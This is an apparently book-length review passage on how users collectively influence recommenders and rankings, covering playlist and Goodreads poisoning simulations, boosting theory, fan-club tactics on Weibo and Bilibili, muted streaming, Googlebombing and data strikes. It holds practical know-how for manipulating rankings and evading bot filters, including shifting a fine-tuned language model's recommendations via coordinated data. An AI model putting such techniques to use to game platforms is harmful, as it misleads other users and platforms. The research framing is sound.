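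Changing the model's settings made little difference, but more training made the model easier to influence, as with classifiers. With 0.1% of the playlists, the rare-track strategy had an amplification of 0.02 after one pass over the training data and 16 after the usual eighteen passes.

### Which songs lose

The list has a fixed length, so every recommendation for the new song replaces one for another song. In the simulation, songs at all levels of popularity lost recommendations, and no artist lost much more than others. Even the hits that the fans used as markers kept their recommendations.

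The quality of the recommendations fell only slightly. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured it by hiding part of each test playlist and checking how well the model predicted the hidden songs. Even with more than 3% of playlists in the collective, fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations replaced a song the listener would have wanted. One likely reason is that the replaced song was often a poor recommendation anyway, since by one measure only about 28% of the model's recommendations matched the hidden songs. Recommendations for the collective's members did not get worse either.

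Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that one person who owns many playlists could also use the method for private gain, and that fans of a famous artist could use it to increase the artist's lead. In the unaltered data, 10% of artists already received 80% of the recommendations.

### Why niche tastes disappear

The fans in the playlist study promote something they like. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) asked whether mainstream users who engage with niche content for other people's benefit can help users whose tastes the recommender has failed to learn.

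The model starts from a table of ratings, in which a rating stands for any kind of engagement. The system cannot learn every entry, so it finds a few patterns that account for most of the table. This is called a low-rank approximation, where the rank is the number of patterns, and is closely related to the matrix factorisation used for Netflix ratings. Each pattern has a weight, called its singular value, and the system keeps the patterns whose weight is above a threshold. The threshold is lower for a company that can afford to collect and process more data.

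A small invented example shows what can go wrong. A site has 14 readers and three books, and each reader likes exactly one of them:

| Readers | Thriller | Romance | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine readers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Four readers | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One reader | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A table this simple has one pattern for each book, and the pattern's weight is the square root of the number of readers who like the book. The weights are 3 for the thriller, 2 for the romance and 1 for the poetry book. If the threshold is 1.2, the system keeps the thriller and romance patterns and drops the poetry pattern. The approximated table is still correct for 13 readers, but the poetry lover's row is now all zeros. With no information about this reader's taste, the system recommends the most popular book, the thriller.

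Fedorova and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in larger tables if the minority and the mainstream like entirely different items and the threshold lies between their weights. Every mainstream user gets their favourite item, and every minority user gets a popular item they don't want. The system drops poetry because its readers are the smallest group. Their pattern is therefore the lightest, and dropping it loses the least information about the table as a whole.

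Gaps in the data can have a similar effect. Fedorova and colleagues describe a table of ten users and ten items in which two of the users each like a single item that nobody else likes. If the system doesn't observe those two of the 100 ratings, the simplest way to complete the table is to fill them in with zeros, which gives a fifth of the users poor recommendations. Other completions are possible, so this outcome isn't certain.

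### Too little boosting and too much

Now suppose that some thriller readers decide to help by engaging with the poetry book, although they have no interest in it. They all give it the same rating, the boost η. The following table shows what happens to the weight of the lightest pattern, with the threshold still at 1.2:

| Who boosts | Boost (η) | Lightest weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 1.00 | The poetry lover gets the thriller |
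| Five thriller readers | 0.2 | 1.04 | The poetry lover gets the thriller |
| Five thriller readers | 0.6 | 1.26 | Everybody gets their favourite |
| Five thriller readers | 1.5 | 1.72 | The five boosters get the poetry |
| All nine thriller readers | 0.6 | 0.85 | The poetry lover gets the thriller |

A boost of 0.2 leaves the third pattern below the threshold, so the system still drops it. With a boost of 0.6, the system keeps all three patterns and reproduces the whole table. The poetry lover gets the poetry, and the boosters still get the thriller because they rated it higher. With a boost of 1.5, the boosters rate the poetry above the thriller, so the system treats them as poetry lovers.

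The last row shows that the boost can also fail when too many readers take part. If all nine thriller readers boost the poetry equally, the system can describe them with a single pattern, a taste for thrillers with some poetry. The real poetry lover doesn't fit this pattern and is as isolated as before. The boost works better when only some of the thriller readers take part, because the ratings for the two books then differ enough for the system to treat poetry as a separate taste.

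Fedorova and colleagues derive general conditions under which boosting is certain to work for an item whose fans like nothing else. The boost must be smaller than every mainstream user's rating of their own favourite, which prevents the mistake in the fourth row. It must also satisfy

t² < min(σ², mη² + s) − ηA√n.

Here t is the threshold, m is the number of members and s is the sum of the squared ratings from the item's real fans. The smallest weight among the mainstream patterns is σ, and n is the number of popular items. A is the largest total rating the members give any one popular item.

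If the boost is too small, mη² + s stays too low. Once that sum passes σ², a larger boost increases only the amount subtracted, not the first part of the expression. The amount subtracted represents the overlap between the boosted item and the members' real tastes. It is smaller when their favourites are spread over many items, so a group with varied tastes has a better chance than a group that all love the same bestseller.

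The conditions are cautious and don't cover the successful boost in the example, where the five members share a favourite and the overlap is large. An algorithm can calculate a suitable boost, but it needs the quantities in the formula, and ordinary users don't know a platform's threshold or the total ratings of its items. Fedorova and colleagues show that the result tolerates some error, and suggest that users could estimate these quantities from their experience of the platform and their folk theories, which are their own explanations of how its algorithm behaves. They don't analyse in detail how a group would collect this information. Users also can't usually choose a boost of exactly 0.6, although they could like a post without sharing it.

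### How the platform can gain

People often boost neglected content to protest against the platform. Fedorova and colleagues argue that the platform can still benefit, and show this for two possible measures of its interests.

The first measure is accuracy, the sum of all users' real interest in what the system recommends to them. In the example, accuracy rises from 13 to 14 when the poetry lover gets the right book. The boosters have corrected a mistake that the company would otherwise have had to fix by gathering more data.

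The second measure is engagement, the sum of all the ratings, which the company can turn into advertising space. Five boosts of 0.6 raise it from 14 to 17. Because the boosts themselves count as engagement, the total would rise even if they helped nobody. The gain also assumes that members add the new activity to their usual activity. If someone spends ten minutes on niche videos instead of their favourites, the total may not change. Advertisers might also care that some of the attention isn't sincere. Fedorova and colleagues acknowledge that collective action could harm platforms with other interests.

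The result on accuracy is more persuasive, but it applies only to boosts that meet the conditions. An excessive boost gives the members recommendations they don't want. The playlist study provides weaker support for the idea that users and platforms can share interests. Recommendation quality fell only slightly in that study, and it rose if the new song counted as a good recommendation.

### The Goodreads test

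Fedorova and colleagues also ran a simulation with data from Goodreads, a site where readers list, rate and review books. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, to recommend young-adult fiction. Given a reader's earlier activity and four books from 2015, the model had to pick the two that the reader had added to their shelf. The training data covered 85,238 readers, and the test data covered another 21,310.

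Without collective action, the model got at least one of the two books right for 98.8% of the test readers, though random guessing would achieve 83%. The model relied heavily on popularity. When readers had chosen a book by a little-known author and the alternatives came from popular authors, it often picked the popular authors' books.

The researchers then chose ten little-known authors to promote. Their collective consisted of 80% of the readers whose shelves included one of the 30 most popular books of 2015. Each member added one of the ten promoted books in place of a less popular title, along with earlier books by one, three or seven of the authors.

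Before the action, the model recommended the promoted books to between 7% and 58% of the test readers who had shelved them, depending on the author. Afterwards, the figure was at least 90% for every author. For Matthew Crow, it rose from 7% to 100%. Adding books by seven authors worked no better than adding books by one. Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%.

The result is hard to apply to real campaigns because no movement is likely to recruit four out of five fans of the bestsellers. Fedorova and colleagues expect that smaller groups would also succeed, given how large the improvement was, but they didn't test any because training more models was too expensive. Each author also had only 10 to 26 test readers.

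It's also unclear whether the model began to recommend the promoted books to people who didn't want them. The overall accuracy score might miss this because it came from choices between two books that the reader had shelved and two random ones, and the ten promoted books would rarely have been among the random ones. The test also doesn't directly confirm the theory, since a language model doesn't build the low-rank table that the theorems describe. But it does show that a different kind of recommender can neglect niche tastes in a similar way, and that a very large group can correct this.

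### How many users try to influence other people's feeds

In May 2025, Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 users in the United States through Prolific, a service that recruits paid research participants. Thirty-two had deliberately interacted with content or avoided it to influence what other people would see. Twenty had interacted and twenty had avoided, including eight who did both. Far more users, 68, had interacted with content to influence their own feed.

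Of the twenty participants who had interacted with content to influence others, sixteen wanted to promote sources they liked or supported on moral grounds. One participant had liked, shared, saved and commented on a TikTok video by a woman raising money for a personal cause, after she asked viewers to help spread it. The reasons for avoiding content were more varied. Eight people wanted to limit material they considered harmful, such as misinformation, and seven mentioned politics.

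The sample is too small and too specialised to show how common this is among all users. The survey also asked about individual behaviour, not agreements with others, so the 32 were not necessarily part of any collective. It does suggest that a campaign wouldn't have to teach everybody that their interactions affect other people's recommendations, since 57 participants already believed this and only 15 believed that they don't. Fedorova and colleagues know of no large-scale experiment on how real users behave when they try to influence the feeds of others, although there are documented campaigns by fans and activists.

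### Why the same effort succeeds on one system and fails on another

The playlist and Goodreads studies each tested one main recommender on one dataset. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) compared several recommenders and several datasets. It also simulated how users respond to recommendations over time and how the system learns from their responses. A typical run had 200 simulated users and 1,000 items, and coordinated accounts tried to promote 40 of the items. In each of 30 rounds, these accounts interacted with the promoted items, the system updated its rankings, and the ordinary users received ten recommendations each and reacted to them.

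The main measure is the share of ordinary users' recommendations that went to promoted items, minus the share in an identical run without the coordinated activity. The following figures are in percentage points:

| Data | Random recommendations | Ranking by popularity | Ranking by several signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND (news) | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.0 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| LastFM (music) | 0.0 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

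The third recommender combines popularity with personal taste, freshness, the behaviour of other users and the quality of the item. Random recommendations gave the coordinated accounts no advantage because they ignore behaviour. Under popularity ranking, the same amount of activity gained almost half of all recommendations on the music data but less than 3% on the news data.

Li and colleagues hypothesize that people keep returning to the same artists, which lets popularity build up, whereas news quickly goes out of date. If they are right, a burst of activity should have a more lasting effect on a music service than on a news site.

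The training method can matter as much as the kind of content. On the music data, the promoted items gained 26 percentage points under standard matrix factorisation, but only 1.5 under a version trained to rank items a user has chosen above the rest. So a group that doesn't know which method a company uses can't infer its chances from a success elsewhere, even on a service with similar content.

Some of the differences come from the amount of activity. The coordinated accounts interacted with the promoted items 1,120 times. A comparison group that spread its activity over more time gained less exposure, but it interacted with them only 552 times, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of acting at the same time from the benefit of acting more. The gains also shrank when Li and colleagues increased the number of users in the music data but kept the coordinated activity constant.

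LightGCN, a recommender that learns from the network of links between users and items, was much harder to influence. On one film dataset, the promoted film gained practically no exposure until the number of added profiles passed 15% of the user base, and the gain was still tiny at 20%. The film reliably gained exposure only at 25% and 30%, and then only by about 3 percentage points. By comparison, well under 0.5% of the training data was enough to plant a signal in the résumé classifier.

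The coordinated profiles also had to include popular films. Profiles that contained only the promoted film had almost no effect at any size, presumably because they had few links to the rest of the audience. A fan who opens an account just to support one film may contribute less than a fan with an ordinary viewing history.

A smaller test of LightGCN shows the effect of the top-20 cut-off. At an injection rate of 5%, an obscure film rose by more than 1,250 places in the rankings but never reached a top-20 list. At 10%, it rose by about another 120 places and had a success rate of 5%. At 20%, it rose by only about 40 more places, but its success rate increased to 97%.

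## How fan and activist communities coordinate their clicks

In the simulations of recommenders, researchers edited the data or controlled the accounts. A real community has to persuade people to change their behaviour, usually without pay, on a system whose rules it can only guess. Many communities do this through a shared norm that members should like, stream or link to some things and leave others alone. The norm is based on a folk theory about what the algorithm rewards. Following it becomes collective action when people do so to change what the system shows to others.

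Fan club organisers routinely form a theory about an algorithm, test it, turn it into simple instructions, share them and watch the result. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of 43 such organisers, or "core fans", in 12 Chinese clubs devoted to pop idols. From 2021 to 2023, two of the researchers joined the organisers' private chats, attended 22 of their meetings, and spent an hour or two each weekday liking, reposting and commenting as ordinary fans do. The team also interviewed all 43 organisers and 15 ordinary members.

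Each club has at least 100,000 followers, and some have over a million. The organisers estimate that about 10% of followers join in daily tasks such as liking and sharing posts, 3–5% join in complicated tasks, and up to 20% join in for a big event such as a new album. Nobody counted the participants, so these percentages are only the organisers' impressions.

### How organisers work out the rules

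Fan organisers believe that advertisers and television producers check a star's online figures before hiring the star. Fans can raise some of these figures, such as album sales and votes, directly by spending money or repeating an action. Engagement on social media is harder to influence, because platforms filter out activity that looks artificial and rarely explain how they weigh the rest. On Weibo, a Chinese social network, the order of comments under a post depends on their "heat". Weibo doesn't publish the formula, but fans have concluded that it probably includes likes, replies and the quality of the commenter's account. They like and reply to favourable comments so that other readers will see those first. After public criticism of this practice, Weibo revised the rules several times, and the fans adapted.

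Organisers usually start with other clubs' tutorials and adapt them by trial and error. The tutorials are public because every club wants as many people as possible to follow its instructions. One organiser heard from a fan at Sina, the company behind Weibo, that a topic is more likely to reach the trending list if people engage with the post at the top of the topic. She wrote a new tutorial, her followers tried it, and the topic trended for about two hours. She took this as confirmation and announced online that the tutorial was useful.

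This was a weak test. The topic might have trended under the old instructions too, and the followers may have worked harder than usual because the tutorial was new. The tip also came from inside the company, so the success doesn't show that fans can discover such rules on their own.

The video site Bilibili tells users that it counts three to five plays of a video per person per day, which makes it easy for fans to write instructions for raising the play count. It is less open about how videos reach its trending list. Fans had heard that a video needed 100,000 plays within 24 hours, along with enough likes, shares and comments, but they saw some videos reach the list with fewer plays and others miss it with more. This ruled out a simple play threshold, and fans had no other theory to replace it, so they kept experimenting.

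### Why groups on the same platform act differently

Good instructions take into account who will follow them as well as how the algorithm works. On Weibo, fans can try to raise a comment by posting many replies under it. Organisers believe this works only if the people replying have a paid membership and "die-hard fan" status, which requires them to interact with the account they are commenting on for at least five days out of 30. If others join in, Weibo may treat them as bots and push their comments to the bottom.

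Chinese fans of Korean pop are relatively few and easy to coordinate, so their organisers let only qualified members use the method. Fans of Chinese celebrities are too numerous to control, and their organisers tell everyone to avoid it. An unqualified member can do harm, unlike in the formal model of planting a signal, where an additional member can only help. A large group may therefore have to give up a method that a smaller one can use.

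One organiser believed that YouTube counts at most five views of a video per day from a logged-in user. European and American fans typically watch a video three to five times a day, so their clubs tell them to stay logged in to make every view count. Chinese fans often watch more than that, so their organisers advise against logging in. Both instructions make sense if the organiser is right about the limit, but the clubs' use of them doesn't show that the limit exists.

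### Turning a theory into something people will do

Core fans choose the targets and make the tutorials, while ordinary fans carry out the tasks and pass the instructions on. Most tutorials are images, because text suits only very simple tasks and many people won't watch a long video. Fan clubs with devoted members use detailed instructions, while those with more casual members accept a less effective method if more people will follow it.

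The organisers also fit tasks to fans' schedules and devices. On Bilibili's website, a video can play in a loop, but the mobile app requires a tap every 20 minutes. One organiser therefore asks for plays in the morning, when many fans are at work at their computers. During live streams, an app can tap the screen automatically on Android phones but not on iPhones, so Android users do most of the tapping.

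Members still ask whether their small contribution matters, and whether others would do the work without them. Organisers answer with stories of stars who got contracts after their figures improved. They also use what fans call "guilt-tripping", reminding members of the star's past struggles, describing the star as having nobody else to rely on, and warning of what will happen if the fans do nothing. Some clubs consider participation when they hand out benefits such as early access to concert tickets, which mildly penalises members who don't take part.

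In December 2020, according to Xiao and colleagues, Weibo created a separate trending list for entertainment after fans had repeatedly manipulated the main one. This is good evidence that these campaigns affected Weibo's rankings, but it doesn't show how much any particular method contributed. The organisers had no data from the platform and judged success mainly by whether their comments ranked above those of rival clubs.

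The researchers mostly observed successful clubs, so the methods may also look more reliable than they are. One of the researchers is an organiser with nearly 20,000 followers, which gave the team access that outsiders would not have had. But the clubs sometimes adopted the team's suggestions, so the researchers influenced some of the practices they were studying.

### Muted streaming on Melon

A music chart is easier to understand than a recommender because it mainly counts plays and downloads, and fans only have to learn which ones count. Until 2020, the South Korean streaming service Melon ranked songs by plays in the past hour, so a fan who played a song once an hour could support it in 24 charts a day. Buaeri's *Melon Takes Action Against 'Eumwon Sajegi', Removes Real-Time Chart* reported that in May of that year, Melon announced it would count plays over 24 hours, with only one play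 per person for each song. This would have cut the daily contribution of 5,000 fans playing a song every hour from 120,000 plays to 5,000. Melon also removed the rank numbers to make people less absorbed in competing, according to Asia Economy's *Melon, Chart Aggregation Standard Revised from 1 Hour to 24 Hours*.

Fans then worked out how to influence the charts that followed. *UAENA'S GUIDE TO SUPPORT IU IN HER COMEBACK*, a tutorial for fans of the singer IU, describes a later Melon chart that combines the number of listeners in the past hour with the number in the past 24 hours. Downloads make up 60% of each listener's contribution and streams 40%. Between 1 and 7 a.m., the chart ignores the past hour, presumably to prevent small groups from dominating it while most people sleep. If the guide is correct, playing a song ten times in one hour achieves no more than playing it once, but playing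 it again in the next hour still helps.

Muting the sound makes it easier for fans to leave a song or playlist on repeat while they work or sleep, and the service counts the streams as usual. In August 2023, the Korea Music Content Association announced that its Circle Chart, which combines data from several services, would stop counting muted streams. Cho reported in *Circle Chart to stop adding muted streams to listen count* that they made up 7% of all weekly streams and that the association did not consider them a proper way of listening to music. Three days later, Melon announced that it would exclude streams with the volume at zero from 1 October, according to Soompi's *Melon Announces Muted Streams Will No Longer Count Towards Its Charts*. Taken literally, this rule would still count streams played at the lowest audible volume.

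The 7% includes all streams played with the sound off, whether or not the listener belonged to a campaign. Their effect on the chart depends on how they were distributed among songs. If every song received the same proportion of muted streams, removing them would leave the order unchanged. If they all went to songs that together had a tenth of the streams, they would account for 70% of those songs' total. The charts counted muted streams, so they must have helped the songs that received the most of them. But neither announcement included a comparison of the charts with and without them, so it isn't clear how many places any song gained.

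### Links that moved Google's results

In the 2000s, groups of people changed Google's search results by putting links on their own websites, a practice known as Googlebombing. Google ranked a page partly by the words in links to it, so a page could rank highly for a phrase that didn't appear in its text. As Lenssen explained in *Googlebombs Defused?* (2007), participants agreed on a page and a phrase, then used the phrase as the text of their links to the page. The best-known campaign made George W. Bush's official biography a top result for "miserable failure", and opponents responded with another Googlebomb.

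The evidence that users moved the ranking is much better here than in the fan campaigns. An official biography is unlikely to call a president a miserable failure, so the result is hard to explain without the links. Google also confirmed the effect. In January 2007, Moulton and Carattini announced in *A quick word about Googlebombs* that the company had improved its link analysis to reduce the impact of many Googlebombs. Searches for the targeted phrases would now typically return articles about the campaigns. Google was aware of fewer than a hundred well-known cases.

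Participants had two advantages over today's fan clubs. They chose phrases that few other people used in links, so a small number of new links could outweigh the existing ones. They could also test their theory by typing the phrase into Google, whereas a fan who wants to influence a personalised feed can't see what strangers see.

Google had long tolerated the practice because it affected only obscure searches. The company acted when more people began to mistake the results for its own opinion, according to a statement in eWeek's *Googlebombs Away*. Its solution was a detection program, but the Google engineer Matt Cutts acknowledged in *Detecting Googlebombs* that it failed to flag the search for "failure" when Google reran the program in December 2008. By then, the links between websites had changed, and so had the way Google collected pages.

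In a similar campaign in 2018, according to Xiao and colleagues, activists on Reddit upvoted posts that connected Donald Trump with the word "idiot", and Google's image search began returning pictures of him for that word. News coverage of the campaign probably strengthened the effect, which would make the activists' contribution harder to measure.

### Avoiding a post or a recording

Some norms require people not to engage with a post directly. In 2018, Twitter users urged one another to criticise posts by sharing screenshots, because they believed that even a hostile reply or retweet would promote the original. *When Users Control the Algorithms* (Burrell, Kahn and colleagues, 2019) found this advice among 8,875 tweets that mentioned Twitter's algorithm. One user posted 23 nearly identical versions of it, and others spread it under the hashtag #UseScreenshots. A screenshot also preserves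 the post if its author deletes it, and makes the criticism harder for the author's supporters to find.

Burrell and colleagues documented the belief and the norm but did not measure whether any post lost visibility. The belief is plausible, since the ranking code that X (formerly Twitter) published in 2026 has no separate way to recognise that a reply is critical. However, that code is from a later system, and it can't show how many people would have seen a particular post if its critics had replied.

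Avoiding a post can remove only the engagement that the people avoiding it would otherwise have provided. If a post would have attracted 5,000 replies and 200 critics share screenshots instead of replying, it still gets 4,800. Avoidance will have little effect on a post that is popular with its author's supporters, unless the post is close to a cut-off, such as the threshold for a trending list.

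When Taylor Swift re-recorded albums whose original recordings she did not own, her fans encouraged one another to play the new versions instead of the old. On a chart that counts plays, switching is more effective than only avoiding the old version or only promoting the new one. If the old version of a song has 1,000 plays and the new one has 800, the new version takes the lead when 101 plays move to it from the old one. Only removing plays from the old version, or only adding plays to the new one, would take 201.

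Karan and colleagues cite the campaign but do not measure its effect. High rankings for the new versions would not prove that the norm worked, since Swift was promoting them herself and many people were curious to hear them. A better test would be to check which version a service recommends to listeners who don't follow the norm, and whether this changed as more fans switched.

### Boosting creators on TikTok

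TikTok users have also tried to help creators whose work they thought the platform was hiding. Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) found in *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* that users believed the algorithm suppressed videos because of their creators' social identity, a belief the researchers called the "identity strainer theory". Some users deliberately interacted with certain content to find out what the algorithm favours, according to a summary of the research in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024).

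*Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes a Black autistic creator who was frustrated that TikTok was not promoting people like them. The creator said other users had tagged them in a video to bring Black autistic creators to a wider audience. The researchers analysed only ten videos, and the example doesn't show whether the tags led TikTok to recommend the creator to more people.

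Supporters can help a video by engaging with it even if they are wrong about why it has few viewers. If the cause is bad luck, more likes and comments may lead TikTok to show it to others. But if TikTok has excluded the creator from recommendations altogether, the same effort might achieve nothing.

Maris, Caplan and Thach (2025), in *Taking back and giving back on TikTok*, studied 192 videos in which creators and viewers tried to direct the value of their activity to particular people and causes, a practice they call "algorithmic mutual aid". Zhao (2025), in *Boosting popularity*, examined 900 comments written to raise the visibility of posts on the Chinese platforms Douyin, Xiaohongshu and Weibo, and 492 discussions of the practice. Zhao concludes that these comments keep posts in circulation for longer and spread them further. But people are more likely to boost posts that already interest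 them, so measuring the comments' effect would require comparing boosted posts with similar ones that nobody boosted.

### Can a group test its theory better than one person?

Folk theories are often wrong, and when a group acts on a wrong one, many people make the same mistake. Burrell and colleagues describe how fans of a Korean boy band tried to get the hashtag #TEMPO_XIUMIN onto Twitter's trending list. When it didn't trend, they blamed errors in the algorithm. One fan suspected the underscore, and the group switched to #XIUMIN24x7. Even if the new hashtag had trended, they couldn't have known whether the underscore had been the problem, because they had also changed the words.

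Data & Society's *Strategic Knowledge* describes a TikTok creator who asked why the app showed videos by trans people to hostile conservative viewers. Commenters speculated that TikTok did this deliberately because arguments keep people on the app. *Algorithms and the "Anti-Preference"* tested the related belief that TikTok sometimes confines a video to a hostile audience, and partly confirmed it using patterns in interactions and comments. This supports the users' account of what happens but doesn't show that TikTok intends it. Many campaigns don't need to know the intent, as long as their account of what happens is reliable.

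A group can, in principle, test such an account far better than one person. Suppose that posts get 1,000 views on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000, and that a certain change would add 200 views. If one person publishes five posts with the change and five without it, the difference between the two averages will vary by about 632 views through chance, which is too much to detect a gain of 200. If 1,000 members each publish one post, and a random half of them make the change, the chance variation falls to about 63 views, and the group can detect the gain. Real view counts are more uneven, so a group might need more posts, but it would still have a great advantage.

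The fan clubs did not use this advantage in the tests that Xiao and colleagues describe. To run a proper comparison, an organiser would have to ask half the members not to follow the new tutorial, which is difficult when every like seems urgent. Organisers also need to convince members that their work matters, so they have a reason to announce successes and keep quiet about failures. When clubs copy each other's tutorials, they can spread errors as easily as discoveries. Because platforms keep changing, users also have to revise their theories repeatedly. DeVito (2021) notes that researchers had largely neglected this process except among professional and power users.

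A field experiment on Reddit came much closer to a proper test. For *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news*, Matias (2023) worked with the moderators of r/worldnews, a discussion group with over 14 million subscribers, and used software to randomly assign 1,104 discussions of articles from unreliable news sites to one of three conditions. Discussions in the first condition had a message with a request to check the article's claims and post links to evidence. In the second, the message also included a suggestion to consider voting the article down. The third had no message.

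Matias and the community expected the request for fact-checking to backfire, because additional comments might make the articles look popular and push them up the ranking. Dozens of experienced community leaders had contributed to this prediction over several months. Instead, the articles fell by an average of 25 places out of 300 when the effect was greatest. The first page shows fewer than ten articles, so such a fall could remove an article from most readers' view. Members could hardly have discovered this effect by watching individual posts.

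The finding is less certain than its size suggests, because the analysis Matias planned in advance found no clear effect on the ranking. The fall appeared in a later analysis, which accounted for articles in the experiment competing with one another for places. The request to vote lowered the articles' vote scores but had no discernible effect on their rank, although it was the only message that explicitly asked readers to influence the algorithm.

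Even an accurate theory of how an algorithm works may strengthen the platform's hold on its users. Nadia Urban argued at a conference in July 2026 that people who learn to use an algorithm for their own ends also absorb its norms (reported in Bruns, 2026, *How User Understandings of Algorithmic Governance Serve to Extend the Power*). Weibo fans who want their replies to count pay for a membership and return to the same accounts day after day, which benefits Weibo whether or not their favourite comment reaches the top.

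## Withholding, deleting and moving data

People on a data strike jointly withhold or delete their data to lower a system's performance or put pressure on its owner, whereas fan clubs want a platform to count as much of their activity as possible. In some countries, strikers can require a company to delete data it already holds.

### How a strike differs from a boycott

A boycott takes business away from a company. Someone who cancels a streaming subscription also stops producing viewing records, so most boycotts of technology companies include a data strike. But people can strike without boycotting, as when an Amazon customer keeps buying but writes no reviews. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) point out in *Data Strikes* that this opens protest to people who can't afford the alternatives.

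The two methods also hurt a company in different ways. A boycott reduces sales immediately and may raise the company's costs per customer if enough people leave. A strike first has to make the service worse. Worse recommendations may then reduce sales, and if they get bad enough, people who never joined the strike may leave too.

Poisoning differs from both because it supplies misleading data instead of none. A private opt-out is harder to tell apart from a strike. People who stop a chatbot company from training on their conversations purely for privacy have withheld data, but like people who mute the same word, they aren't acting toward a shared goal. They also haven't made a demand that the company could meet to get the data back.

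Some people wrongly think they have withdrawn their data. Vincent and colleagues, in their framework for data leverage, cite a study of people who left the dating app Grindr. Only a minority of those who deleted the app had tried to close their account or remove their personal data.

### Why losing data changes so little

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as the amount of training data, n, grows. No amount of data can remove all of the error. The part that more data can remove, the reducible error, often falls roughly as a power of n:

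E(n) = c · n^(−b).

If a strike removes a share d of the data, the reducible error is multiplied by (1−d)^(−b). The exponent b depends on the task and the model. A value of 0.1 gives a flat curve and 0.5 a fairly steep one:

| Data removed | Rise in reducible error, b = 0.1 | Rise in reducible error, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 30% | 4% | 20% |
| 50% | 7% | 41% |
| 90% | 26% | 216% |

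On the flat curve, a strike would have to remove 99.9% of the data to double the reducible error, because most of the data repeat what the rest already contain. If 1,000 viewers liked the same two films, the system can still link the two films after 300 of those viewers delete their records.

The calculation treats the strikers' data as a random sample, but a group can have a larger effect by choosing who strikes. In one set of film ratings that Vincent, Hecht and Sen used, the most active 10% of users supplied 38% of the ratings. With b = 0.1, losing those ratings would raise the reducible error by about 5%, compared with 1% for losing the ratings of a random tenth of users.

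A strike can also concentrate on one topic. Suppose horror films account for 1% of all ratings and strikers remove half of those. This is only 0.5% of the data, and losing it raises the overall reducible error by 0.05%. But if predictions about horror depended only on horror ratings, the error there would rise by 7%. The real figure would be lower, because a person's other ratings also help predict their taste in horror.

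### The film simulations

Vincent, Hecht and Sen tested these ideas on ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They used two datasets, one with a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users and one with 20 million ratings. For each of 16 group sizes, from 0.01% to 99% of users, they removed the ratings of randomly chosen users and retrained a matrix factorisation recommender.

To measure surfaced hits, the researchers took the films in each person's test ratings that the person had given four stars or higher. If there were ten, they counted how many appeared in the system's top ten for that person. Strikers kept using the system as guests, so they saw films ranked by average rating. Boycotters left, so all their hits counted as lost.

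With all users' data, the smaller system surfaced 77.4% of the hits. A boycott by 30% of users reduced this to 53.9%, and a strike of the same size reduced it to 76.7%. Nearly all of the boycott's effect came from the boycotters' absence, since losing 30% of users would by itself lower 77.4% to about 54.2%.

The strike's effect was small in absolute terms, but it removed about half of what personalisation had added, since ranking films by average rating for everyone lowers performance by only 1.4 percentage points. A strike by 37.5% of users reduced the system's performance to that of a method introduced in 1999. Vincent, Hecht and Sen argue that small differences on this scale can be worth a great deal, and cite a figure of $1 billion in revenue from personalisation at Netflix. They had no sales data, so the simulation can't show what a strike would cost a company.

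The larger dataset was harder to damage, especially for people who did not strike:

| Strike by 30% of users | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Strikers | about 1,800 | about 41,400 |
| Benefit of personalisation lost, all users | 50% | 37% |
| Benefit lost by users not on strike | 25% | 4% |

The strikers gave up all personalised recommendations, which alone accounts for a loss of about 30% in both cases. In the larger system, they did little harm to other users, who lost a quarter of the benefit only when 77% of users went on strike.

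The researchers also simulated strikes by half the members of a particular group and measured the effect on the other half. When half the horror fans struck, surfaced hits fell by 0.24% for the remaining horror fans and 0.03% for everyone else. When half the women struck, surfaced hits fell by 0.38% for other women and 0.09% for men. A strike by half of the most active users did 1.84 times as much harm to non-strikers as a strike by a random group with the same number of ratings.

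Targeted strikes thus hurt a narrow area more, but the losses are small and fall on people who resemble the strikers. Vincent, Hecht and Sen suggest that a competitor could win over the dissatisfied horror fans. They also expect some women to refuse to join a strike that mainly makes a useful service worse for other women. A strike by half the artists, however, slightly improved recommendations for the remaining artists.

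These are early results from one kind of recommender trained on star ratings. The simulated company also deleted the data on request and retrained immediately, which real strikers can't count on.

### Giving the data to a competitor

Diminishing returns help people who give data to a small company. With b = 0.1, a newcomer that obtains a fifth of an incumbent's data has only 17% more reducible error than the incumbent. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage"*, tested this on four tasks. They measured the share of the gap that the newcomer closed between a low-data baseline and the incumbent's full performance. If the baseline gets 10% of images right and the incumbent 95%, a newcomer that gets 78% right has closed 80% of the gap.

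The following shares of the incumbent's users, or of its data, were enough:

| Task | Half the gap | 80% of the gap | 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending Pinterest items | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Predicting film ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Classifying images | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Detecting toxic comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

When 30% of users both contributed their data to a competitor and deleted it from the incumbent, the deletion closed at most another 5% of the gap. Contributors can therefore keep using the old service and lose hardly any of their influence. Giving a competitor a copy doesn't use up the data, and the incumbent only has to let people download their records.

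The newcomer's good results apply mainly to the people who contributed data. Vincent and Hecht also tested the recommenders on a fixed sample of users, many of whom had given the newcomer no data. Its performance then rose only in proportion to participation, because it couldn't personalize recommendations for users who hadn't contributed. The image and comment datasets didn't identify users, so the percentages for those datasets refer to data points, not people.

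Closing most of the gap may also matter less than it seems. On the comment task, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, a model trained on 1% of the data already scored about 0.90, and one trained on 20% scored 0.96. For a service with 100 million users, 20% is 20 million people. The newcomer must persuade them to export their data and, if it is to earn anything, to use its product. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge in their framework that a lack of capital or the trouble of switching could still prevent the newcomer from competing.

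### Do language models miss the data?

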